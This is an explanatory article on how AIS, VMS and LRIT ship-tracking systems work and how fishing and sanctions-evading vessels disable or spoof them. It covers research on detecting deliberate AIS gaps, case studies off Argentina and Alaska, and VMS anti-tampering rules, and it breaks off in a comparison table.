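# Disabling and Spoofing of Mandated Vessel Tracking in Fisheries and Sanctions Enforcement

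## What ships must report, and who receives it

Most large merchant ships, and many fishing vessels, must carry equipment that automatically reports their identity and position. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), designed to prevent collisions, openly broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed over VHF radio. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) sends a fishing vessel's position by satellite to fisheries authorities, not to the public. Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT) sends a larger ship's position to its flag State, the country that registers the ship and has primary jurisdiction over it at sea. Other governments can obtain LRIT data under set conditions. Fisheries officers use these kinds of records to find illegal fishing, and sanctions investigators use AIS to follow cargoes of embargoed oil. To avoid detection, some crews switch the equipment off or make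 it send false information. A ship can also disappear from the record, or appear in the wrong place, without its crew having caused it.

### One position report

The *MSC Antonia*, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Normally, a receiver on such a ship computes its latitude and longitude from the signals of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS. The navigation system passes this position to the AIS transponder, which adds the ship's identity number, speed, course and heading and transmits everything in a radio burst of less than three hundredths of a second.

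Any AIS unit within radio range decodes the burst, and the officer on a nearby ship sees a labelled symbol on a screen. A shore antenna picks it up for the port's traffic controllers or the coast guard, and a satellite in low orbit may receive it too. Companies such as Spire Global merge satellite and shore reception into worldwide feeds. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) points out that no public feed has global coverage, though US and Danish agencies publish regional ones. Groups such as Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks activity at sea, plot the reports on a public map. Each dot on the map marks the position a ship reported, which nothing in the chain so far has confirmed.

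### How AIS works

A standard position report holds 168 bits. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's format tables, 30 of them carry the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit radio identity number. Others give the ship's position, in steps of a ten-thousandth of a minute of arc (about 20 centimetres), and its speed, course, heading and rate of turn. The crew sets the status field by hand, using values such as "at anchor" and "engaged in fishing".

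Every six minutes, the ship sends a second message with its name, call sign, type, dimensions, draught, destination and IMO number, which is named after the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The difference between the IMO number and the MMSI matters a good deal to investigators because the MMSI starts with a three-digit country code and can change when the ship changes flag, while the IMO number stays with the hull through every change of name, owner or flag. But a ship that reports its position every six seconds sends sixty position reports for each message with an IMO number, so most of what a receiver collects is tied only to the MMSI.

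How often a ship reports depends on its equipment and its speed. The current technical standard is *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Class A units, which meet the IMO's carriage rule, normally report every ten seconds at up to 14 knots, every six seconds from 14 to 23 knots, and every two seconds above that. Turning shortens the interval, and a ship at anchor reports every three minutes. Class B units, a simpler type for vessels outside the IMO rule, typically report every 30 seconds at ordinary speeds.

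All these stations share two VHF channels by taking turns. The standard divides each minute into 2,250 slots of about 27 milliseconds, and one position report fills one slot. Units normally take their timing from satellites. A Class A unit listens to the channel to find a slot its neighbours have not reserved, transmits in it, and includes in the message how many more minutes it will keep that slot. The scheme needs no central controller. The simplest Class B units, known as carrier-sense units, don't reserve slots and transmit when they detect an unused one.

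This arrangement works for ships that receive only nearby signals. A unit may reuse a slot reserved by a station more than 120 nautical miles away. A satellite, however, receives messages from many such areas at once, and these can collide at its antenna. The standard therefore sets aside two more channels for a shortened message to satellites, which ships send every three minutes. The message gives position only to a tenth of a minute of arc (about 185 metres) and has no time stamp, so the receiving system has to add one. The Coast Guard's tables describe this message as intended for Class A units and the more capable type of Class B. A small fishing boat with a carrier-sense unit is therefore easy to lose far from shore, even when its equipment is working.

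The AIS protocol has no way to prove who sent a message. Its error check catches bits corrupted by noise, but a well-formed false message passes it. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes the MMSI as a writable field in an unauthenticated message, so any AIS transmitter can send under any ship's number. The position can also be falsified through GPS, because civilian GPS signals are mostly unauthenticated too.

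IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) tighten the requirements for units installed from 1 January 2029. They call for a mechanism to detect disabling and prevent unauthorised changes to data, and they allow only an authorised agent of the manufacturer to alter the IMO number. Each unit must also broadcast its own equipment number. These measures should make casual falsification harder on new installations, but they do not authenticate the message, so a receiver still cannot distinguish a compliant unit from another radio imitating one. Older units can also stay in service.

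### The closed systems: VMS and LRIT

A VMS unit takes a fishing vessel's position from GNSS and, unlike AIS, sends it by satellite to the authority that manages the fishery. National and regional authorities decide which vessels need a unit and how often it reports, commonly every hour or two. Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* contrasts AIS, which crews can generally turn off without penalty, with government-mandated VMS, which the flag State can track. Governments often tightly restrict access to VMS data, so a vessel that is visible to its own fisheries ministry may be invisible to the country whose waters it is approaching. The units used in some national programmes resist tampering better than those in others.

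LRIT does for merchant shipping roughly what VMS does for fishing. The legal text, reprinted in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Changes to MCA's 2002 SOLAS V Publication*, covers passenger ships, cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) or more, and mobile offshore drilling units, all on international voyages. A ship that carries AIS and stays within range of coastal VHF stations does not need LRIT.

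Under IMO's *Performance Standards for and Functional Requirements for the Long-Range Identification and Tracking* (2022), the unit on board sends only its equipment identifier, the ship's position and the time. A service provider ashore then adds the ship's name, IMO number and MMSI, so the crew does not type in the identity that governments see, although it can with AIS. The standard also rules out insecure broadcast links and requires data centres to notify the flag State when a ship stops transmitting.

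Under Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), ships report their position every six hours by default. A ship travelling at 18 knots covers 108 nautical miles in that time, so the reports are too infrequent to show a meeting with another vessel. Governments can remotely shorten the interval to 15 minutes or request a position on demand, but they need a reason to check on the ship first.

IMO's *Long-range identification and tracking (LRIT)* explains that a ship's report passes through a communications provider to a data centre chosen by the flag State, and an international exchange routes it onward. The flag State may receive reports from its ships anywhere. A port State may obtain them once a ship has declared that it intends to call. A coastal State may obtain them for foreign ships within 1,000 nautical miles of its coast, except while the ship is in its flag State's territorial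 sea or another country's inshore waters. Whoever requests the data pays for it. The flag State can also refuse to share its ships' reports with coastal States for security "or other concerns", which gives it considerable discretion.

LRIT and AIS have no interface with each other, according to UNOLS, an organisation of US academic institutions that operate research ships. Changing an AIS message therefore does not alter the LRIT report. But both systems can use the same GNSS receiver, in which case a false satellite fix would make both reports wrong.

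### What the law requires

The duty to carry AIS comes from Chapter V, Regulation 19 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The IMO adopted the requirement in 2000 (IMO, *AIS transponders*). The regulation, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *2015 Code of Federal Regulations Implementing the AIS Provisions* (2015), covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Summaries often shorten this to "over 300 tons, and all passenger ships", which omits the separate threshold for domestic voyages.

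People often describe fishing vessels as exempt, and in practice most are, but the treaty leaves that decision to flag States. Chapter V defines "all ships" to include fishing vessels, and a clause quoted in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025) directs each flag State to determine how far Regulation 19 does not apply to them. Flag States have the same discretion over ships below 150 gross tonnage on any voyage and ships below 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, so they can make exceptions even to the rule for passenger ships "irrespective of size".

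AIS rules differ between jurisdictions, so two trawlers of the same size on the same fishing ground can have quite different obligations. The 2015 text of the US rule covers commercial self-propelled vessels of 65 feet or more in US navigable waters and lets fishing vessels use Class B units. The European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels from 15 metres, according to *Automatic Identification System Spoofing*, a briefing by the ocean conservation group Oceana.

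Ships that carry AIS under Regulation 19 must keep it operating at all times. The only exception in the regulation itself is where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information. However, the regulation requires ships to take the IMO's operating guidelines into account, and these allow a master (the ship's captain) to switch AIS off. A master may do so if they believe that continuing to transmit would compromise the ship's safety or security, for instance in waters where pirates operate, and should record the reason in the log. US law includes a similar exception in the rule itself, and adds that the crew should report the silent period to the authorities and resume broadcasting once the danger has passed.

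The treaty text allows LRIT to be switched off in exceptional circumstances and for the shortest possible time, and it requires the master to inform the flag State without undue delay.

In February 2026, all 27 EU member States, the European Commission and six shipping bodies proposed new work on the guidelines in IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026). Three months later, the IMO adopted *Amendments to Chapters IV and V, and the Appendix* (2026), which changes Regulation 19 to let ships carry either AIS or its successor, the VHF data exchange system, from 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object beforehand. The tonnage limits and the duty to keep the equipment on do not change.

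| | AIS | VMS | LRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must carry it | Ships within SOLAS Regulation 19; fishing vessels where flag State or local rules require it | Fishing vessels that national or regional fisheries rules specify | Passenger ships, cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards, and mobile drilling units, on international voyages |
| Who sees the data | Anyone with a receiver or access to a feed | Fisheries authorities; access for others is often tightly restricted | Flag State; port and coastal States on request; search and rescue services |
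| Reporting interval | Class A: 2 to 10 seconds under way, 3 minutes at anchor. Class B: usually 30 seconds when moving | Set by each authority, commonly one or two hours | 6 hours by default, adjustable down to 15 minutes |
| Protection against tampering | Annual test on SOLAS ships; no authentication of messages | Varies by national programme | Approved equipment and secure links; provider ashore adds the identity |
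| May the crew switch it off? | On SOLAS ships, for safety or security, with a log entry; many fishing vessels have no duty to transmit | Generally not without the authority's consent | In exceptional circumstances, briefly, and the master must inform the flag State |

### Why enforcers came to rely on AIS

The closed systems, VMS and LRIT, report to governments and have stricter rules than AIS for switching them off. In principle this makes them better suited to enforcement, but they depend heavily on the flag State, which may be slow, poorly equipped or uninterested. A coastal State that suspects a foreign trawler often cannot see its VMS track, and insurers and journalists have no right to LRIT data. AIS is open to all of them because its messages are meant to warn nearby ships, so any ship nearby must be able to read them. Once satellites could receive these messages, they provided a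 record of ship movements far from land that people could read without the flag State's permission.

Regulation 19 lists "monitor and track ships" among the functions of AIS, and the 2024 performance standards include giving coastal States information about a ship and its cargo. Global Fishing Watch says that AIS was not originally designed for monitoring, which is fair as a description of its main purpose. The distance from which ships can be monitored has changed, and so has who monitors them.

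Hiding from AIS is valuable for the same reason. Each coastal State controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. An unlicensed vessel gains from entering the zone unseen, or from transferring its catch to a refrigerated cargo ship without a public record of the meeting. Some crews have a lawful motive and want to keep competitors from finding a good fishing ground.

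Operators of tankers that carry sanctioned oil also gain commercially from a missing or false track. It obscures where the cargo came from, which makes the oil easier to sell, finance and insure. The IMO's 2024 standards cite the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry such oil under obscure ownership and doubtful insurance, as one reason for revising the equipment rules.

### Gaps and false positions

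An AIS gap is a period in which no receiver picks up a message from a ship, whatever the cause. If a trawler's track stops near the edge of a foreign EEZ and resumes two days later, the crew may have switched the unit off to fish inside the zone, or the unit may have kept transmitting while satellites failed to separate its messages from those of other ships. Poor reception alone can produce gaps of hours or days, according to Global Fishing Watch, so a gap on its own is weak evidence of intent.

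In self-spoofing, a ship broadcasts a false position or identity for itself. Oceana gives the example of a large fishing vessel whose AIS track appears to cross the state of Colorado. A false identity is less conspicuous and may first show up when two ships transmit the same MMSI at once. A shared MMSI can also be innocent, because a flag State sometimes reassigns a number without managing to contact the vessel still using it. According to a Global Fishing Watch figure cited by Oceana, spoofing of all kinds makes up less than 0.25% of AIS signals. That figure presumably excludes spoofing that went undetected.

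In GNSS spoofing, someone outside the ship transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. Receivers across the area compute a wrong position, and each ship's transponder broadcasts it. Investigators attributed the grounding of the *MSC Antonia* to such interference, and the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues later found the same pattern at the same place in AIS data from January 2025, four months before the grounding.

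## Fishing vessels that switch off AIS

Most AIS gaps are not evidence that a crew switched off its transponder. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) estimates that deliberate disabling accounted for only 11 to 16% of the fishing activity hidden by gaps in that region between 2017 and 2022. Technical problems such as thin satellite coverage hid the rest. To find crews that switched off AIS, researchers must first exclude gaps caused by poor reception.

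### Why a working unit goes unheard

An AIS satellite covers about 5% of the Earth's surface at a time and stays within range of a given spot for only a few minutes, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Considerations when using automatic identification system (AIS) data*. Even with many satellites in orbit, the number overhead changes a lot from hour to hour. A typical satellite takes about 12 hours to return to the same place, so a gap of six or eight hours in a vessel's AIS record may only mean that few satellites passed overhead.

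Crowded waters also cause AIS messages to be lost, especially those from the weaker Class B units. The Taiwanese fishing vessel *Hung Yu 212* had AIS gaps throughout a long stay in the South Atlantic. In *Illegal Fishing and Human Rights Abuses at Sea* (2019), Oceana did not treat these gaps as suspicious, because the vessel carried a weaker type of unit in an area with patchy coverage. Taiwan's fisheries agency said it had received the vessel's VMS reports normally the whole time.

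The change from shore to satellite reception also creates false alarms. More than 99% of the messages that Global Fishing Watch obtains from shore stations come from within 50 nautical miles of land, according to the organization's *Data Caveats*. A vessel leaving that belt starts to depend on satellites, which often receive poorly near busy coasts, so its track may break off even though its AIS unit is working. When satellites lose a vessel approaching port and the crew turns the unit off after docking, the record shows a gap that begins at sea and lasts for months.

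### How the classifier works

In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) produced the first global dataset of suspected disabling, meaning AIS gaps that a stated test classifies as probably deliberate. They applied four rules to 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019.

A gap must last at least 12 hours, which allows for the uneven passage of satellites. It must lie more than 50 nautical miles from shore, beyond the zone where shore and satellite reception meet. It must also lie where reception is good, which the team defined as satellites receiving more than 10 messages per vessel per day. The team calculated this rate for each part of the ocean, separately for Class A and Class B units.

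The remaining rule is that satellites must have received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. Such a vessel had a working transmitter and good reception shortly before it went silent, which makes a technical cause less likely.

Suppose satellites receive 20 positions from a trawler between midnight and noon, 210 nautical miles from shore in an area of good reception, and then nothing until six the next morning. The classifier counts this 18-hour gap as suspected disabling. If satellites had received only eight positions before noon, the classifier would not count the gap, even if the captain had switched off AIS.

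The team chose the threshold of 14 by testing many combinations of thresholds and time windows on a labelled set of disabling events from exactEarth, a satellite company whose data were not used in the main dataset. In these tests, 86% of the gaps that the classifier flagged were labelled deliberate. It wrongly flagged 3.72% of the gaps that were not deliberate. If the 86% precision holds for the full dataset, 14% of its 55,368 events, or about 7,750, were not deliberate.

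The team ranked the candidate rules by their F0.5 score, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of deliberate events that a classifier catches, and gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The chosen rule scored 0.739 with a precision of 0.86, which implies a recall of about 0.47. This estimate is approximate because the team scored the rules over repeated rounds of testing, but it means the classifier missed roughly half of the deliberate events in the test. The dataset therefore probably omits many real cases, even within the waters it covers.

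Precision also depends on how common innocent gaps are. The published scores imply a test set with about two innocent gaps for each deliberate one. If the ratio in the real data were five to one, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.72, and about 15,600 of the gaps it flagged as deliberate would be innocent. A map of hot spots can still be useful with that many errors if they are spread out, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse a particular ship based on one gap. Several flagged gaps by the same ship are stronger evidence, although a faulty transmitter can also fail repeatedly.

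### Which vessels went silent, and where

The suspected disabling events came from 5,269 MMSIs under 101 flags. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study's waters had at least one such event. Suspected disabling hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the time that fishing vessels spent in those waters.

The range reflects doubt about very long gaps. The upper figure, more than 4.9 million hours, counts every gap at full length, while the lower figure caps gaps at two weeks. The team's two methods of estimating where a vessel spent its time during a gap agreed for gaps shorter than two weeks but diverged for longer ones. More than half of the hours in the upper figure come from gaps longer than two weeks, so a fairly small number of long gaps has a large effect on the total.

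| Fishing method or flag | Suspected disabling events | Share of vessel time hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting longlines (long lines of baited hooks) | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% |
| Squid jiggers (lines and bright lights, at night) | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% |
| Tuna purse seines (nets that encircle a school) | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% |
| Trawlers (towed nets) | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% |
| Other methods | 4,173 | 2.0–4.0% |
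| China | 15,624 | 3.0–5.4% |
| Taiwan | 12,867 | 3.8–6.3% |
| Spain | 4,100 | 6.5–13.8% |
| United States | 3,543 | 4.7–8.3% |
| Other flags | 19,234 | 2.5–5.0% |
| All vessels | 55,368 | 3.2–6.0% |

Tuna purse seiners were hidden for by far the largest share of their time, while longliners had the most hidden hours in total. Among flags, China had the most hidden hours and Spain the highest rate. In the study's table, the four named flags together account for about 63% of the hidden time, but its text gives 82%. Comparisons between flags also need care because vessels from richer countries are more likely to carry AIS, and only vessels that carry it can switch it off.

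Four regions accounted for more than 40% of the hidden hours. The waters beside Argentina's EEZ had 16%, the northwest Pacific 13%, the waters beside West African EEZs 8%, and the area near Alaska 3%. All but the area near Alaska have a reputation for illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing.

### What the places have in common

To investigate why crews disable AIS, Welch and colleagues divided the ocean into quarter-degree squares and compared every square that had at least one suspected disabling event with an equal number of randomly chosen squares that had fishing but no such event. They used boosted regression trees to tell the two groups apart.

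A regression tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a square lies within a certain distance of shore. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds many in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The resulting model can capture effects that rise and fall, such as a peak at a particular distance, and the researcher can calculate how much each variable contributed to the prediction.

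The team built one model for all vessels and one for each of the four main fishing methods, using eight variables. Four described human activity: distance to shore, distance to marine protected areas, distance to reported pirate attacks, and hours of loitering by refrigerated cargo ships. The other four were ocean conditions that stood in for good fishing: chlorophyll, sea surface temperature, the variability of that temperature, and the energy of ocean eddies. Given one square with disabling and one without, the models on average ranked the square with disabling as the likelier one about 83% of the time.

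Loitering by refrigerated cargo ships was the strongest predictor of AIS disabling, accounting for 49% of total importance overall and 37% for squid jiggers. These ships collect catch from fishing vessels at sea, a practice known as transshipment. It is often legal, but it can mix illegal catch with legal catch before inspection. Disabling was most common in squares with 1,000 to 10,000 hours of loitering, while visible fishing mostly took place in squares with 100 hours or less. More than half of the squid jiggers' disabling events occurred close enough to a loitering cargo ship for a transfer to have taken place.

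One fishing vessel had switched off its AIS when it met a refrigerated cargo ship, but the meeting came to light by accident because a second unit attached to its fishing gear kept broadcasting. The flag State confirmed the transshipment, which both ships were authorised to carry out.

Distance to shore mattered most for longliners, at 33%. Disabling peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles, where most EEZs end, and more than 96% of the events next to an EEZ were next to a foreign one. Much of the world's best fishing also lies just outside these boundaries, but the amount of fishing could not explain the peak beside the EEZs of Argentina, Russia and Peru, where the share of disabling was larger than the share of fishing. Disabling was also twice as likely as fishing to occur in or beside EEZs with overlapping claims, such as those of Japan and Russia around the Kuril Islands. Overlapping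 claims may weaken policing or leave captains unsure which country's patrol will turn up.

Some vessels appear to switch off AIS for lawful reasons, such as avoiding pirates or hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Distance to reported pirate attacks was the leading predictor for tuna purse seiners, with 22% of the total importance, because many of them disabled AIS off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. For trawlers, chlorophyll, which indicates the plankton that supports fish, accounted for 50%. Trawlers mostly work on continental shelves, where good ground is limited and competitors can follow a boat's AIS track to it. The link with chlorophyll could also reflect illegal fishing, since poachers prefer places with plenty of fish too.

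These percentages measure how much each variable helps to predict where disabling occurs, so the 49% figure is not the share of silent vessels that were transferring catch. Some of the apparent effect of loitering may also come from the amount of fishing, which was not among the eight variables. A square needs only one event to count as a disabling square, so heavily fished squares have more chances to qualify, and refrigerated cargo ships tend to wait near large fleets.

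The team found no relationship between AIS disabling and protected areas that ban fishing. Oceana mapped a vessel that disappeared from AIS for 15 days while moving past the Galápagos reserve, but the global evidence suggests that this is not a typical place for vessels to disappear.

### Argentina and Alaska

In 2011, before the South Korean trawler *Oyang 77* came to Argentina, New Zealand charged its captain with dumping fish and under-reporting the catch. Oceana counted 77 gaps of at least 48 hours in the trawler's AIS signal between April 2014 and February 2019. Of these, 73 occurred outside Argentina's EEZ but within 60 kilometres of it, and four occurred inside.

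Three of the vessel's gaps inside the zone began in January 2019, on the 19th (53 hours), the 23rd (57 hours) and the 27th (283 hours, or nearly 12 days). Its signal returned on 7 February, the day Argentina's coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside the zone. Officers found more than 142 tonnes of hake, squid and other fish on board. The owner paid 25 million pesos, about $550,000 at the time, and lost the fishing gear before Argentina released the vessel in March.

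Welch and colleagues count nine disabling events by the *Oyang 77* in January and February 2019, more than Oceana found in those weeks, because they include gaps as short as 12 hours. The higher count makes it more plausible that the vessel habitually switched off its AIS. But only the last gap ended with officers on board, and nobody has shown what the vessel did during the others.

The Chinese squid jigger *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668* is suspected of having disabled its AIS twice on the high seas beyond Argentina's EEZ before the coast guard encountered it. On 28 April 2020 a patrol ship saw it inside the zone with its lights on, catching squid. The crew ignored orders to stop, switched off the lights, hauled in the gear and fled. According to MercoPress' *Chinese jigger which had escaped arrest* (2020), the patrol ship pursued it into international waters and gave up after several hours in a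 storm. By then the officers had recorded the vessel's identity and position. Argentina contacted the owner, and in mid-May the jigger sailed to Puerto Madryn under escort to face charges. The case rested on what the patrol had seen, and the AIS gaps were only consistent with it.

The same month, about 100 jiggers, mostly Chinese, were accused of waiting outside the EEZ until nightfall, then switching off AIS and going in to fish, according to Oceana (2021). But a missing signal does not prove that a particular vessel fished illegally, as Mongabay cautioned in *Dark ships off Argentina ring alarms over possible illegal fishing* (2021).

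American trawlers off Alaska produced a similar hot spot of AIS disabling, but Welch and colleagues interpreted it differently. They inferred from the setting that the trawlers were hiding good fishing grounds from other boats. The regulator could still track the trawlers because they must keep VMS running, and the region is one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world. The study did not ask any captains, but the explanation is convincing. Argentina, by contrast, probably had no access to the VMS data of the foreign fleets outside its zone.

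The AIS record alone doesn't show whether a vessel switched off for a legitimate reason or to hide a crime. An investigator also needs to know whose waters are nearby, whether the vessel may fish there, and who else was tracking it. In *When fishing boats go dark at sea, they're often committing crimes*, Welch therefore opposes a general ban on switching off AIS, because a ban would expose crews to pirates and competitors. She proposes treating switching off near a foreign EEZ or a loitering cargo ship as a risk factor that helps authorities decide where to send patrols and which vessels to inspect in port.

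### What the dataset leaves out

The rules that remove false alarms also exclude all gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where most marine protected areas lie, and in areas of poor reception. They exclude every gap shorter than 12 hours, although a vessel near a boundary could cross it, fish and return in that time. Vessels with weak Class B units often fail the test of 14 positions, so the dataset probably under-represents smaller boats.

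The figure of 3.2 to 6.0% also excludes vessels that never carry AIS. Only about 2% of the world's 2.9 million fishing vessels carry it, although according to Global Fishing Watch they do more than half of the commercial fishing beyond 100 nautical miles from shore and up to 80% of fishing on the high seas. The figure is therefore a share of the activity of vessels that normally broadcast, not an estimate of all hidden fishing, much less of illegal fishing.

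Gaps in AIS data can still reveal problems in other records. In their northeast Pacific study, Welch and colleagues compared where vessels disabled AIS in shark habitat with shark catches reported by countries other than the United States. The two generally matched, but in seven areas many vessels had disabled AIS and few sharks were reported. Mexican vessels accounted for 90% of the overlap between AIS disabling and shark habitat in those areas, and Mexico had reported four sharks. The team estimated that 30,000 to 48,000 sharks might be missing from the reports, but warned that this was probably too high because vessels with AIS off may be travelling or transferring catch rather than fishing.

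### Newer counts

Global Fishing Watch still uses the same four rules. It acknowledges that its map of reception quality dates from 2017 to 2019, and it is working on monthly updates. Satellite coverage and traffic have changed since 2019, so the classifier may now exclude areas where reception has become good and include others where it has worsened. *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* extends the yearly counts for each vessel to 2025. It lists suspected disabling separately from "unexplained" gaps, which last longer than six hours but fail the stricter test.

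Oceana's *Keeping fishing vessels visible* (2025) identified 464 Spanish-flagged vessels with repeated or prolonged AIS gaps during 2024. Spain also had the highest rate of any flag in the global study by Welch and colleagues. Oceana gives two different totals for the hours these vessels were not transmitting, 88,714 and 132,420. In the EEZs of Spain, France and Portugal, it counted gaps of 6 to 24 hours and excluded only those within three nautical miles of a fishing port. Many of its cases are therefore gaps of the kind that Welch and colleagues rejected as unreliable because they were too short or too close to shore.

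Oceana's case is stronger for the 50 vessels it reported to the Spanish government, because staff checked each one by hand against a second commercial database. One vessel had more than 120 AIS gaps in the year, mostly of 6 to 17 hours. Its signal repeatedly disappeared as it left port in Galicia and returned further out, which could reflect concealment but also resembles the loss of signal between shore and satellite reception. Another vessel, in international waters, had six gaps totalling 126 days.

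EU law is also stricter than the law in much of the world. Fishing vessels required to carry AIS must transmit continuously, and since 2024 their masters have had to notify the authorities when they switch it off. An unexplained gap in transmission can be an offence whatever the vessel was doing. Few member States have imposed effective penalties, according to Oceana, and Spain has acted only after specific complaints.

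The practice appears to have continued off Argentina. The country's navy has seen foreign vessels switch off their tracking systems to fish inside the EEZ, according to CNN's *Why Argentina's military is deploying to surveil hundreds of Chinese fishing boats*. Past tracking data show the same concentration of lost signals.

The criminologists Stephen Pires, Emilie Christiansen and Dylan Spencer analysed thousands of suspected disabling events off West Africa and found that 11 ships were responsible for 73% of them, as Adkins reported in *Now you see them* (2026). The ships went silent repeatedly, often in the same places, and sailed under flags of convenience, meaning the flags of countries other than their own. The global study had found at least one event for more than 40% of vessels, which would be far too many to investigate. If the West African result holds elsewhere, inspectors could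 cover most of the silent periods by focusing on the few vessels that repeatedly go silent.

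## Tampering with fisheries vessel monitoring systems

When a vessel stops reporting to a vessel monitoring system (VMS), fisheries authorities have more evidence than someone studying an AIS gap from shore, who has only the missing messages. Authorities decide which VMS units vessels may carry, and they can require units that report certain faults, store past positions and reply to requests for the current one. A captain can still cut a cable, but the authority will probably notice, and the captain then has to explain the gap, repair the unit or return to port.

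### How the units resist tampering

A VMS model usually needs type approval before fishing vessels can use it, meaning the authority has checked it against its rules. In the United States, the manufacturer supplies two working units for each region or fishery, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) tests them for at least 90 days, which may include trials at sea. eCFR's *Vessel Monitoring System Type-Approval* (2020), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, also requires the manufacturer to report any change to a functional component within two days. NMFS can revoke the approval of a model that no longer meets the rules.

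An approved US unit must generate a specially marked report when it powers up or down, when someone disconnects its antenna, and when it loses its positioning signals. It stores 1,000 positions in memory that survives a power cut, enough for almost 42 days at one position an hour or about three and a half days at one every five minutes. When power returns, the unit must resume reporting without help from the crew. An onboard alarm also indicates malfunctions, so a captain can't easily claim not to have noticed one.

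The US rules separate the part of the equipment that the crew uses from the part that reports the vessel's position. Fishers send email and catch forms from a terminal, but nothing they do on it may affect the GPS antenna or the position reports. The unit automatically fills in the position on each form. All data must be encrypted during transmission, and only authorised users may change how often the unit reports.

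The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), through which governments manage tuna and other migratory fish, puts more emphasis on physically securing the tracking device. WCPFC's *Commission Vessel Monitoring System* (2014) requires the satellite positioning receiver and the transmitter to share one tamper-proof enclosure, so that no connection between them is exposed. The commission's more detailed standards also call for a physical mechanism that blocks access to the processing unit and for inspections to confirm that any tampering would leave visible signs.

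EU law focuses more on the captain's conduct than on the inside of the device. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196 requires a device that has a unique serial number and that crews cannot detach from the vessel in normal use. It must record a position at least every ten minutes, although devices already in use may be exempt, and it must store positions whenever it cannot transmit. The captain must not interrupt the power, obstruct the antenna, erase data, send false data or remove the device.

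Reporting intervals matter as much as seals do. A vessel travelling at 10 knots could go five nautical miles into a closed area and come out again between two hourly reports. If it reported every five minutes, it could go less than half a nautical mile in. eCFR's *VMS and DAS requirements for vessel owners/operators* requires reports every five minutes from US scallop vessels on declared trips offshore and hourly reports from most other vessels under the same rule.

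Authorities can also poll a unit, which means requesting its position at a moment the crew cannot predict. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (European Parliament and Council, 2023) requires national monitoring centres to be able to poll units at all times. In the Pacific, the commission must receive a reply within 90 minutes. If a unit cannot be polled, it must report at least once an hour, or the vessel must carry another means of two-way communication.

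### The traces of interference

If a longliner's VMS unit loses power at 10 p.m. near a closed area and restarts at 4 a.m. 30 miles away, the record in the US system should contain a power-down report, six hours without positions, and a power-up report. From this record, the authority can tell when the gap began and ended and how far the vessel moved, but not whether someone unplugged the unit or a fuse blew.

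EU rules allow a captain to switch off the vessel's tracking device only in port or at a landing site, and only after notifying the authorities. When the device is switched back on, its first position must be within 500 metres of the last one recorded before it was switched off. A captain who switches it back on farther away has therefore broken the rules, whatever the vessel did in the meantime.

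A unit with a blocked antenna still has power, so it leaves a different record from one that has lost power. If only the communications link fails, the unit stores its positions and sends the complete track later. If it also loses its positioning signals, it has no track to store. A corroded connector can have the same effect as deliberate obstruction, so someone has to inspect the hardware to tell them apart. eCFR's *Requirements for Enhanced Mobile Transceiver Units (EMTUs)*, which covers US vessels on the high seas, gives inspectors access to the unit, its antenna, the connectors and the cable. The Pacific standards do the same.

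Removing the unit from a vessel is harder to detect from the data alone, because the unit can still send plausible reports. The authority then depends on a patrol, an aircraft or another tracking system to find the vessel away from its reported position.

The Pacific commission's standards require staff to follow up anomalies such as a vessel appearing on land or moving at excessive speed. A plausible false position is harder to detect. Seals and encryption protect a position only after the receiver has computed it, so during GNSS spoofing an intact unit will encrypt and send a wrong position.

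An independent measurement of the vessel's position could expose this. The Pacific standards provide for such a measurement on units that use Argos, a satellite system that can locate a transmitter from the shift in its radio frequency as a satellite passes overhead. The commission compares the Argos position with the GPS position in the report. However, WCPFC's *Commission VMS Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* (2026) does not list Argos among the communication gateways, so this check probably covers few vessels today, if any.

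### What happens when a unit goes silent

All three regimes let a vessel with a failed unit stay at sea for a while if the crew reports its position by other means. The Pacific timetable below dates from 2013 and also appears in WCPFC's *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026), a draft update that the secretariat submitted to members in August.

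| | US high-seas vessels | EU vessels | WCPFC high-seas vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting | Every hour | Every 2 hours, or 30 minutes when fishing in or near restricted areas | Units must be capable of hourly reports |
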